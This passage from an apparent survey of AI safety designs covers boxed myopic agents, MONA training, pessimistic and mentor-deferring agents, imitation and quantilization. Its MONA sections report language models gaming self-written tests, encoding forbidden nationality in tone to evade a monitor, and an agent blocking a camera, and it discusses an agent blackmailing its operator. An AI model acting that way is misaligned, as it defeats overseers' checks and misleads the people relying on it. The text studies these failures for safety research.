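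Two further theorems show that BoMAI's predictions become accurate for both the mentor's behaviour and its own. In the long run, BoMAI's expected reward per episode is therefore at least as high as the mentor's. Cohen and colleagues expect it to be far higher, though they do not prove this, because no person learns everything they could from their observations.

For the safety theorem, they call a world-model benign if the rewards it predicts match some feature of the real world that does not depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in that episode. They then assume that any model which is not benign, but is almost perfectly accurate about what actually happens, needs more memory during the episode than the true model. Under this assumption,

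as β → 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with benign models → 1.

The proof first shows that if β is small enough, BoMAI will very probably stop choosing models that need more memory than the true one. It then shows that the models BoMAI chooses become accurate. By assumption, every accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the true one, so BoMAI stops choosing those models.

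The theorem does not establish how small β must be or how many episodes the process takes. For the early episodes, Cohen and colleagues argue only informally that the agent should quickly learn that an open door means no more reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. They acknowledge that this argument is "hand-waving". BoMAI also requires far too much computation for any computer to run.

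### How plausible is the memory assumption?

A model of both the room and the outside world would seem to need more memory than a model of the room alone. Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence in ten environments from OpenAI Gym, a collection of simple simulated tasks. For each environment, they took the smallest neural network among the agents with above-median scores and compared the width of its largest layer with the number of variables describing the environment.

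Larger environments generally needed wider networks. A pendulum with three variables needed a width of 8, and a difficult walking task with 24 variables needed 1,600. But an easier walking task, also with 24 variables, needed only 400, so the difficulty of the task may explain much of the pattern. The comparison is also between separate environments, whereas the assumption is about a room and the larger world that contains it. Cohen and colleagues present the exercise only as a sign that researchers could test the assumption.

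The assumption also has a theoretical weakness. The true model has to be right about every action the agent might take, while a dangerous model has to be right only about the actions the agent does take. A dangerous model could save memory by being wrong about untried actions, and use that memory to model the outside world. This might not take much memory, since a crude rule such as "the reward will be 1 if the operator runs this program" needs far less than a simulation of a city. The assumption is therefore plausible for models that simulate the outside world in detail, but much less certain for models that contain a simple false belief about it.

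### What an agent can do within one episode

BoMAI has no use for power outside the room, but it has an incentive to influence the operator, who decides its reward. If he asks for a solution to a problem, the agent will try to give him a convincing one, which will be correct only to the extent that he can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Cohen and colleagues do not consider this dangerous, because people can discover the fault and try again. They suggest that the operator use the next episode to ask for the best argument against the proposal, which should help him judge the next proposal better.

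This works for mistakes that people can undo. It helps less if the operator carries out a program that spreads before anyone finds the fault. BoMAI's objective does not include what happens outside, so it has no incentive to cause such damage or to prevent it. If a proposal with a hidden harmful side effect looks slightly better than a safe one, BoMAI will offer the harmful one.

Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously. The agent could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. They reply that the agent can act outside only through the operator, so he can defeat the threat by doing nothing once he leaves. They add that the agent's most credible threat would probably not be an existential catastrophe. The first reply answers an open threat well, but an operator whom the agent has deceived would not know to do nothing.

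Without the room, counting reward only within the episode gives much less protection. An agent that cares only about its current test could still have a reason to mount an attack like the one on Hugging Face if it has network access and enough time. The danger depends on how much the agent can do before the episode ends, and a fast agent can do a great deal in an hour.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

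Few useful agents could work in a sealed room. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method for agents that act in ordinary environments. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The agent learns to maximise only

immediate reward + approval

for its next action. The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer may think about this for as long as necessary, but must not wait to see what the action leads to.

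MONA is meant to prevent what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, where an agent takes two or more steps that work only in combination and gets a high total reward in a way its designers would not want. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes the later reward back to the earlier steps, so it reinforces the preparations for the hack. MONA reinforces a preparatory step using only the reward and approval that step receives at the time. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the step as part of a hack, as long as the step doesn't look especially useful.

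Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control its present state, reward and approval, but not any later ones. They also show that if the approval accurately measures how well an expert would do after each action, the agent earns at least as much reward as the expert, and is therefore optimal if the expert is.

### Three tests

In two of their experiments, Farquhar and colleagues used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash as the agent and gave it two-step tasks. The two training methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the second reward also affected training on the first step.

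In the first task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and earned reward if they were valid and correct, whether or not they covered the whole problem. It then wrote a program and earned reward for passing its own tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, then poor programs that passed them. The MONA-trained model had a lower measured reward but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. Both models had tried easy tests during training, so MONA's better result was not simply due to the model never finding the trick.

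In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, and cash flow did so 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion, and its decisions became almost always correct. The MONA-trained model stayed at about 70 per cent accuracy, the best possible without nationality.

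The monitor did not cause the concealment. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally made it reward mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary model still hid the information in its tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 for pushing a box into the hole and loses 0.01 at every step. The camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block its view and push in both boxes. In a version limited to 50 steps, the penalties total at most 0.5, so this trick earns at least 1.5, while the intended behaviour earns less than 1. An agent that looked far enough ahead found the trick, while a fully myopic one with accurate approval pushed in only one box. When Farquhar and colleagues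 made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all.

### Where approval fails

MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that listed the expected answer for each test. Farquhar and colleagues discouraged this by penalizing long programs. They advise designers to keep each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate, but they do not know how small that would be for an agent far more capable than people.

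Hacking also returns if approval depends on real outcomes. In one version of the loan task, a fixed copy of the model completed each application, and its result served as approval for the rewriting step. The agent soon learned to convey the nationality through its tone, which influenced the copy's decision. A prediction market could fail in the same way. Traders who noticed the hidden signal would correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the rewrite.

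Most overseers would themselves be trained models, so it matters whether approval can be learned. Heath (2026) tested this in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. He trained one classifier to predict the intended behaviour and another to predict hacking, then used the difference between their predictions as approval. The table compares his best result with the original team's released data, which come from a neural-network version of the task.

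| Training | Runs with hacking | Runs with intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (released data) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval (released data) | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (Heath's best) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Heath's agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and he ran most versions only once. He points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. His result therefore shows that learned approval is hard to make useful, but not whether it would stay safe with full training.

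### Could approval create long-term goals?

BoMAI calculates which actions will bring the most reward in the current episode, so its horizon is part of how it chooses. MONA only determines which behaviour training strengthens. Turner's point that an agent need not come to want the reward that trains it also applies to an overseer's approval. If the overseer keeps approving actions that help with distant goals, the training may produce an agent that cares about distant goals.

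Farquhar, Lindner and Shah accept this possibility in a blog post also called *MONA*. They write that an agent might think about its own goals and choose a single action that commits its future selves to them. Training gives it no incentive to do this, but the kind of agent that otherwise performs well might also be inclined to do it. They credit the concern largely to Richard Ngo's essay *Arguments Against Myopic Training*. One reader compared such an agent to a series of generations, each looking after its own interests and perhaps trying to constrain the next. The team replied that they hoped for little such conflict, because the overseer's approval is meant to make long-term plans possible.

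Even perfect optimisation over a short horizon would not guarantee safety. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. A short-sighted agent can therefore earn a high long-term reward by luck, and that reward could come from a successful hack. They consider this much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks. That judgement is reasonable if successful long-term hacks are rare among the plans that look good at each step.

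### The pressure for longer horizons

A developer who adopts MONA gives up some measurable reward for safety benefits that are mostly impossible for them to measure. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance, so a MONA-trained program would have been unlikely to learn it. In the programming task, MONA's advantage appeared only on tests that were not used in training, and no such tests exist for many real tasks.

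The team did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025. When a reader of the blog post asked why companies had not adopted the idea, one team member declined to speculate about companies' reasons, but noted that ordinary training gets more observed reward and that there was not yet much serious reward hacking to prevent. The second point is weaker now, after METR's findings of frequent cheating on hard tasks and the attack on Hugging Face. The first still applies, and it grows stronger as customers give agents longer projects. Farquhar hopes a coalition will support designs that are good enough rather than as powerful as possible, provided people feel confident they can still have the things they want. He calls this a gamble. The core team has since moved on to other work.

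## Can an agent avoid disasters it has never observed?

An agent with a long planning horizon has good reason to experiment, but some experiments destroy the agent or do irreparable damage. Designers cannot foresee and forbid every disaster, and an agent cannot safely learn by trial and error that an action is fatal.

Much reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can get from any state of its environment to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. Researchers call such environments ergodic. The real world is not ergodic, so thorough exploration can be disastrous.

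### Why thorough exploration ends badly

An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its value approaches the best value possible from its current position. This standard is lenient because it ignores whatever the agent has already lost. An agent stuck in a trap still meets the standard, since no policy could do better from there.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent meeting even this standard will be either destroyed or incapacitated. They show that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning roughly that the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to cause it. They call the agent incapacitated if its own destruction becomes inaccessible. In the real world, a person can destroy themselves with just a pen, so an agent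 without any means of destroying itself would have lost most of its other abilities too.

To see how the proof works, suppose the agent pulls a certain lever ten times without benefit and never pulls it again. Now consider a second environment that is identical to the true one until the eleventh pull, after which the agent receives the maximum reward forever. The agent's experience would be the same in both environments, so it would also stop pulling the lever in the second one and get less than the best possible value whenever the lever was within reach. An asymptotically optimal agent cannot do this, because the second environment is computable too, so it must pull the lever again. The same argument applies after eleven pulls or a million, and to any computable course of action that the agent keeps having the chance to try.

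If each attempt at one such course of action has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, the agent has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.004 per cent chance of surviving 1,000. Because the attempts never end, the agent is certain to be destroyed eventually.

The proof assumes that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach the maximum. An agent sure of almost perfect reward forever would have nothing to gain from the lever and could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues add that every asymptotically optimal agent known at the time would keep exploring even then.

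AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, and it may stop exploring. In a simplified example, one button always pays 0.5. Another pays nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or never pays. The agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to the second button never paying and 1/4 to it paying from the start. With γ = 0.9, trying it on the first step has a value of about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for ignoring it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it never pays rises to 102/103. Another try then has a value of at most 0.46, so the agent never tries it again, even though the button might soon start paying.

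Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and it bothered him that he could never find out. Still, AIXI stops experimenting only when the expected loss from an experiment, averaged over its world-models, outweighs the expected gain, so it would accept a small chance of disaster if the likely gain were large enough.

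### A mentor who does the exploring

People let children explore under supervision, so that any injuries are ones they can recover from. Cohen and colleagues apply a similar idea in an agent called Mentee, which leaves all its exploration to a mentor. Like BoMAI, the agent in the sealed room, Mentee hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor. Otherwise, it chooses the action with the highest expected reward. They prove that Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, while the probability that it hands over control falls to zero.

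An approximate version of Mentee ran on a ten-by-ten grid with reward dispensers and inescapable traps. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee received more reward on average than its mentor or any of three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7 per cent of its steps.

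This makes Mentee's exploration as safe as its mentor, but when Mentee is trying to earn reward, it can still generalise wrongly from what it has seen and take an action that leads to disaster. Preventing that requires a different way of scoring plans.

### Scoring a plan by its worst plausible outcome

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that starts with a list of world-models and updates their weights by Bayes' rule, as AIXI does. Its designer picks a number β between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent takes models in descending order of weight until their total weight exceeds β, and ignores the rest. It then scores each plan by the lowest value it has under any of these models, and picks the plan with the highest score.

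Suppose such an agent runs a chemical reactor and has three world-models. The table shows the value of three plans under each model.

| Plan | Model A (weight 0.70) | Model B (weight 0.26) | Model C (weight 0.04) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present settings | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.585 |
| Run the reactor hotter | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.706 |
| Use an untried catalyst | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.873 |

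An agent that maximises the average uses the untried catalyst. So does a pessimistic agent with β = 0.95, which ignores C because A and B together have a weight of 0.96. With β = 0.99, the agent must include C. The worst-case values are then 0.55, 0.30 and 0, so the agent keeps the present settings.

Before acting, the agent decides whether to ask its mentor. It draws one world-model at random according to the weights, and one model of the mentor's behaviour in the same way. It then calculates the value X of letting that mentor act in that world. If Y is the worst-case value of its own best plan, the agent defers when

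X > Y + Z

where Z is a positive random number drawn afresh each time. It also defers whenever Y is 0.

In the example, Y is 0.55 when β = 0.99. Suppose that Z is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, and that the agent is sure the mentor would run the reactor hotter. If the agent draws model A, X exceeds Y by 0.20, so the probability that it defers to the mentor is 10 per cent. The probability is 5 per cent if it draws B and zero if it draws C. Overall, the agent defers about 8 per cent of the time.

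If the mentor then runs the reactor hotter and nothing goes wrong, model C loses weight. Once the combined weight of A and B exceeds 0.99, the agent ignores C and tries the catalyst. That would be a mistake if C was wrong about the heat but right about the catalyst. The safety theorem relies on another kind of model, which ordinary experience cannot discredit.

### What the theorems guarantee

The first result concerns performance. With probability 1, the agent's value is in the long run at least as high as the mentor's:

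lim inf (V of the agent − V of the mentor) ≥ 0

The second is that the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. If the mentor's way of acting stayed clearly better, the agent would keep deferring and see the results. All its plausible models would eventually predict those results correctly, so the mentor's way of acting would get a high worst-case score. The agent would then adopt it, or something at least as good.

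For the safety result, Cohen and Hutter define an event E as a set of histories that each end in an action. The event happens when the agent's history, up to and including the latest action, is in that set. It is unprecedented if it has never happened before. For example, E might be "the latest action starts a runaway reaction".

The theorem uses a world-model that we can call the warning model for E. It copies the true environment exactly until E happens and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. If w(E) is the warning model's prior weight, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

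1 − (1 − β) / w(E)

This approaches 1 as β approaches 1. The theorem does not rule out the mentor causing E while acting for the agent. If the mentor would never cause E, then E will probably never happen.

Until E happens, the warning model makes the same predictions as the true model, so the ratio of their weights stays the same. The models left out of the plausible set weigh less than 1 − β in total, so the set includes the warning model whenever its weight is above 1 − β. When it is included, any plan that would immediately cause E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then either finds a plan with a better worst case or asks the mentor.

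The remaining risk is that unlucky observations temporarily reduce the true model's weight, and the warning model's weight with it. Cohen and Hutter derive the bound above by using a standard theorem about fair bets to show that the true model's weight has at most a 1/c chance of ever falling to 1/c of its starting value.

The designers do not have to describe E, or even think of it. With β close enough to 1, the agent will also probably never take an action that the mentor would never take. A further corollary is that causing an unprecedented event is probably useless to the agent, judged by its worst-case score. For example, if no one has ever seized control of the agent's reward, the agent would see no benefit in doing so.

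These results require the agent's world-models to include the true environment, and its models of the mentor to include the mentor's true policy. They also require real rewards to stay above some positive minimum, so that a lasting reward of 0 can represent a disaster the agent has never seen. The safety theorem also requires that whether E has happened is easy enough to compute, because otherwise the warning model might be too complex to be on the agent's list.

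### How pessimistic must the agent be?

The theorem covers one event at a time, and the required β depends on the event. For example, if the agent uses Solomonoff's prior, the true model is 100 bits long, and checking for E adds 20 bits, then the warning model's weight is 2⁻¹²⁰. Keeping the risk of causing E below 1 per cent then requires 1 − β to be below about 10⁻³⁸.

Cohen and Hutter address this by letting the mentor act for a long time first, so that the agent starts acting with more weight on the true model. If that weight reaches one half, 1 − β need only be below about 5 × 10⁻⁹. Each further bit needed to describe the disaster halves this threshold, so any given β protects better against simple disasters than against complicated ones.

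Pessimism may also stop an agent from tampering with its reward. In the example of the box and the camera, the distal model gives tampering a low value, and a pessimistic agent that considers both the distal and the proximal model plausible values tampering no higher than that. But if these were the only two models and the distal one was ten bits longer, β would have to be at least 0.9990 for the plausible set to include the distal model. An accident such as a smear on the lens could also discredit the distal model. Cohen and Hutter present this argument as informal and say that such reassurances need more rigorous support than warnings do.

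The safety theorem gives a stronger reason. Interfering with the camera is unprecedented, so it has a warning model. A smear on the lens would not be evidence against that model, because the model differs from the true one only in what it predicts after the interference.

### If the true environment is not among the models

If the agent's list of models leaves out the true environment, every plausible model on the list could fail to predict the same danger. Including every computable environment makes this unlikely, but then no computer could run the agent exactly.

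Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examine a related problem in agents like AIXI. Some of AIXI's hypotheses come from programs that may stop producing predictions, so the probabilities that such a hypothesis gives to the possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Researchers often interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter instead treat it as ignorance, and consider all the ways of distributing it over the possible futures.

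Suppose a hypothesis assigns probability 0.6 to a total reward of 1 and 0.3 to a total reward of 0.5, leaving 0.1 unassigned. The expected reward is between 0.75 and 0.85, depending on where the missing 0.1 goes, and a pessimistic rule uses 0.75. Wyeth and Hutter prove that AIXI's usual definition of value already follows this rule when 0 is the lowest possible reward. Another advantage of the pessimistic value is that, under suitable conditions, a program can approximate it ever more closely from below.

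They write that treating the missing probability as ignorance "does not inherently justify pessimism", and a designer might rescale the probabilities instead. This kind of ignorance also differs from the kind in Cohen and Hutter's theorem. It covers what a hypothesis leaves unpredicted, whereas a bad list is dangerous because its hypotheses make confident but wrong predictions.

Another line of work makes assumptions about the mentor's behaviour. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) measures an agent by its chance of getting through every round without a catastrophe. This is a demanding measure, because an agent that is 99.9 per cent safe in each of 1,000 rounds has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through them all. The paper proves that, in general, an agent that doesn't constantly ask its mentor for help is almost certain to cause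 a catastrophe.

Plaut and colleagues get a better result when the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn, meaning that it belongs to a class an agent could learn if mistakes did no lasting harm. Their algorithm's shortfall and rate of asking for help then both approach zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this result to agents that must also earn reward. Its agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm but asks for help in unfamiliar situations, and the share of steps on which it asks shrinks to zero.

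### Attempts to build one

Cohen and Hutter's agent requires far too much computation to run. Their algorithm searches every possible sequence of actions, observations and rewards up to the agent's effective horizon. With only ten possible combinations per step and a horizon of 44 steps, there are 10⁴⁴ sequences. The agent must also find the most probable models on an infinite list. Cohen and Hutter hope that approximations will preserve the agent's caution.

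A practical version needs a good estimate of its own uncertainty. It can get one from a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts an unknown function from examples and gives a margin of error for each prediction. The margin usually widens far from the examples, where a cautious agent needs the warning. But the standard calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of examples, or about 10¹⁸ operations for a million examples.

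Cohen (2023) writes in his doctoral thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, that both this agent and a pessimistic imitator need more efficient methods of this kind. Cohen, Daulton and Osborne (2022) had already developed one in *Log-Linear-Time Gaussian Processes Using Binary Tree Kernels*. It turns each example into a string of bits and treats two examples as more closely related the more leading bits they share. The time needed grows only slightly faster than the number of examples. For a million examples, the basic count of operations falls from 10¹⁸ to roughly 2 × 10⁷, multiplied by a factor that depends on the length of the strings.

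On a standard set of prediction tasks, the method gave the best probabilities on more datasets than any rival, and it was the fastest on large ones. None of these tasks involved an agent choosing actions. The method's predictions form a series of flat steps, so a search that follows the slope cannot use them to find the best option. Cohen said in the Hear This Idea interview that he was trying to build a pessimistic agent with Gaussian processes, but that it was "tricky" and something was not working.

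An approach that takes less computation is to train an ensemble, a group of separate models fitted to the same data, and to be cautious wherever they disagree. This suits offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed record and cannot experiment. Cohen's recommended reading for the interview includes RAMBO-RL, an offline method by Marc Rigter, Bruno Lacerda and Nick Hawes that trains a world-model to make the agent's policy look bad while still fitting the record. These methods apply the same principle, but the theorem does not cover them. A few trained models may all be wrong in the same way about something missing from the data, and nothing ensures that one of them is a warning model.

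### What the mentor has to provide

The mentor in Cohen and Hutter's design only has to be someone who would not carry out a harmful plan, and does not have to supervise the agent or recognise danger. Some other designs rely on a person to step in before the agent does something harmful, which fails if the plan is too complicated for the person to understand. The same complexity makes it unlikely that a mentor would carry out the plan by accident.

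However, the mentor must be safe in situations that the agent has created. To show that a pessimistic agent can outperform its mentor, Cohen and Hutter give an example in which the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 0.5. They prove that the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever the value of β.

It also shows a weakness in the safety guarantee. Suppose that E is the event that an observer becomes 99 per cent certain that the choices are biased towards heads. A mentor acting alone would probably never cause E, but with the agent in charge E is certain to happen. For β close enough to 1, the theorem implies that the mentor, rather than the agent, will probably take the final step. The agent's choices bring the observer close to 99 per cent certainty, and one of the mentor's coin flips then completes E. In a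 chemical plant, the mentor might likewise cause a disaster by taking a normally harmless action after the agent has made the plant dangerous. The guarantee is therefore much stronger for events that the mentor would not cause under any circumstances than for events that are unlikely when the mentor acts alone.

### Would such an agent be too cautious?

An agent that gave weight to every conceivable disaster would ask for help before every action. Cohen and Hutter report that extreme pessimism, in which an agent assumes the worst possible result of every action, did more harm than good in earlier experiments. Their agent avoids this problem in the long run because the models it considers plausible come to agree about the results of the actions it takes. But the theorems do not establish how long this takes or how many times the agent will ask for help. An agent that makes thousands of decisions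 a second could exhaust a human mentor well before its questions became rare.

The performance theorem guarantees only that the agent will eventually do as well as its mentor, but Cohen and Hutter expect it to do better. To estimate by how much, they suggest asking how often people fail to exploit a pattern that, given what they have seen, is 99 per cent likely to be real. They tentatively answer "very often", so they expect an agent with β = 0.99 to do somewhat better than a human mentor.

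But in the earlier example of a disaster that takes 20 bits to describe, β had to be about 0.999999995, even after long training with the mentor. An agent that cautious can rely on a pattern only when the evidence for it is overwhelming, and people probably miss far fewer patterns with such strong evidence. If they miss very few, the agent would do little better than a program that simply imitated its mentor.

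## Is an agent safe if it imitates people or stays close to what they do?

A program that imitates a trusted person chooses each action by predicting what that person would do. It does not search for plans that earn more reward, so it would hold a sheet of paper in front of the camera only if it predicted that the person would. Imitation removes the incentive to take control of the reward, but it limits the program to decisions about as good as the person's. To get better decisions, many designs let an agent pursue reward while keeping it close to a human-like base policy. Both approaches depend on how well a program can predict people in situations that nobody has demonstrated.

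### How small errors grow

Suppose a program learns to steer from recordings of a careful driver. The driver rarely lets two wheels go onto the verge, so the recordings contain few examples of what to do there. If the program makes one bad turn and ends up on the verge, it will probably make another mistake because it has little to imitate.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) reviews earlier attempts to limit this effect. It cites a 2010 analysis by Ross and Bagnell of a program that errs with probability ε per step in the situations the driver gets into. When the program does the driving, the bound on its errors over a journey of T steps is T²ε. For ε = 0.0001 and T = 100, the bound is one error per journey, whereas adding up the probabilities would suggest 0.01. A better training method reduces the bound to Tε, but only where the program can usually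 recover from a mistake.

These earlier guarantees also assume that the program can start afresh many times. A sales representative who emails clients can't do this, because nobody can reset a relationship with a client. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda wanted a guarantee that holds without restarts.

### Acting only where the models agree

Their imitator has a list of models of its mentor, each of which gives the probability of every action after any history. It updates the models' weights by Bayes' rule whenever the mentor acts. It considers a model plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all more probable ones, where α is a small number the designer chooses.

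For each action, the imitator finds the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it, and takes the action with that probability. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, the imitator asks the mentor to act.

Suppose the mentor runs a chemical reactor and the imitator has three models of the mentor's behaviour:

| Action | Model A (weight 0.70) | Model B (weight 0.25) | Model C (weight 0.05) | Lowest of A and B | Lowest of all three |
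|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the settings | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Add heat | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Vent the tank | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask the mentor | | | | 0.2 | 0.6 |

With α = 0.1, the imitator ignores model C, whose weight is less than a tenth of the total, and asks for help with probability 0.2. With α = 0.01, it includes C and asks with probability 0.6. Either way, it never vents the tank by itself, because the mentor never would under model A. If the mentor vents the tank while acting for it, model A's weight drops to zero.

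Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator in a simulated travel agency, where the mentor chooses restaurants for three clients. For each recommendation, the mentor decides on four features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client, the mentor wants each feature with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3¹² possible models of the mentor, or about half a million. A client leaves once the recommendations clearly fail to match his tastes.

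In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, with α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run and no client left. Clients wanted a recommendation on about three eighths of the steps, and the imitator asked for help on about 4 per cent of those. At step 1,000 of one run, the plausible models still assigned probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44 to a particular recommendation, so the imitator would make it without help with a probability of only 0.11.

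### What the imitator's theorems guarantee

Write θₜ for the probability that the imitator asks for help at step t, w for the prior weight of the true model of the mentor, and |A| for the number of possible actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected value of

θ₀³ + θ₁³ + θ₂³ + …

is at most |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³. A finite sum of cubes allows the imitator to keep asking forever, but its questions must become rarer. If θₜ fell as 1/t^0.4, for example, it would ask about 6,600 times in the first million steps and about 420,000 times in the first billion.

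The bound is far too loose to predict the number of questions. If all the models start with equal weight, the bound for the travel agency is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but the cubes over a whole run cannot add up to more than 32,768.

The true model of the mentor stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. Keeping the risk of losing it below 1 per cent therefore requires α to be no more than w/100, and each tenfold cut in α multiplies the bound on the number of questions by a thousand. The designer also has to estimate w, and Cohen and colleagues can offer no general guidance on how to do so. They suggest having the mentor act alone at first so that the true model gains weight. Its weight nearly doubles at each step where models holding half the total weight confidently predict the wrong action, so twenty such steps could raise it about a millionfold.

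While the true model remains plausible, the imitator's own probability of taking an action is never higher than the mentor's. Cohen and colleagues use this to show that an event that would be extremely unlikely if the mentor acted throughout is also unlikely with the imitator in charge. The theorem assumes that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it. Because it applies to whole histories, it also covers disasters that the mentor completes with a normally harmless action, whereas the pessimistic agent's guarantee does not cover them.

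If the mentor would never cause the event, neither will the imitator. For other events the guarantee is very weak. The bound depends on the square of the number of steps, multiplied by the earlier bound on the cubes. Even if that product were only a million, the theorem would be informative only about events that the mentor would cause with probability below about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Cohen and colleagues do not know whether better rates are possible.

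The theorems also assume that the list contains an exact model of the mentor. Cohen and colleagues accept that this is often unrealistic, but think it plausible that a close approximation would be enough.

### Choosing at random from the better options

An imitator may be cheaper and faster than its mentor, but a developer who wants better decisions than the mentor's has to add some optimisation. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a limited form of optimisation called quantilization. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the probabilities that a person would take them. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. When q = 1, it imitates the person. As q approaches zero, it tends towards choosing the highest-ranked action that the person might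 take.

A quantilizer that picks from the top fraction q of actions makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. For any measure of harm, its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm under the base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives this limit as 10 times for the top 10 per cent and 100 times for the top 1 per cent.

Suppose a share trader is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans, and the plan with the highest expected profit would crash the market. The trader has a 0.1 per cent chance of picking that plan. A quantilizer has a 1 per cent chance with q = 0.1 and a 10 per cent chance with q = 0.01, while a maximiser always picks it. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilization to taking a random apple from a big heap with one rotten apple, but leaves open where a trustworthy distribution would come from.

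Taylor showed that quantilization is the best strategy among those that limit expected harm in this way. A quantilizer is also unlikely to build a maximiser if people rarely would. An agent that merely aims for a good enough result might build one, because a maximiser is an effective way to reach almost any target.

The limit applies to a single choice. If a quantilizer makes ten choices in a row, each from the top tenth of its options, a particular sequence of ten can be up to ten billion times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. A designer could have the quantilizer choose one long-term plan and stick to it, but that requires a trusted distribution over whole plans. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

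The guarantee also depends on how the stated goal is wrong. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) divides an agent's real performance into the reward its designer wrote down and an unwritten part that the designer conveys only through demonstrations. If the unwritten part is never positive and averages at least −k in the demonstrations, the quantilizer's expected performance is at least its expected written reward minus k/q. For k = 0.02 and q = 0.1, the unwritten part lowers expected performance by at most 0.2.

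If the unwritten part can be positive without limit, this guarantee disappears. Pure imitation then has the best guarantee, because some demonstrations may have been excellent for reasons the written reward leaves out, and a quantilizer would discard them for their low scores.

Carey compared quantilizers with imitators and ordinary reinforcement learning on three simulated tasks with deliberately misleading rewards. One rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the fully optimised agent leaned until it fell over. In another, a pinball game, an agent could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. In all three tasks, the optimised agents exploited the written reward and did worse than the quantilizers. But only the quantilizer with q = 0.01 on the hopping task clearly beat imitation. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation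 on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

### A budget for departing from people

Developers of language models have usually limited optimisation with the KL divergence, which measures how far a policy π departs from a base policy b. For a single choice it is

KL(π‖b) = the sum over all actions a of π(a) · ln( π(a) / b(a) )

The divergence is measured in nats. It is zero if the policies are identical and infinite if π might take an action that b never would. It is also the average amount of evidence that π's actions give an observer that they came from π rather than b.

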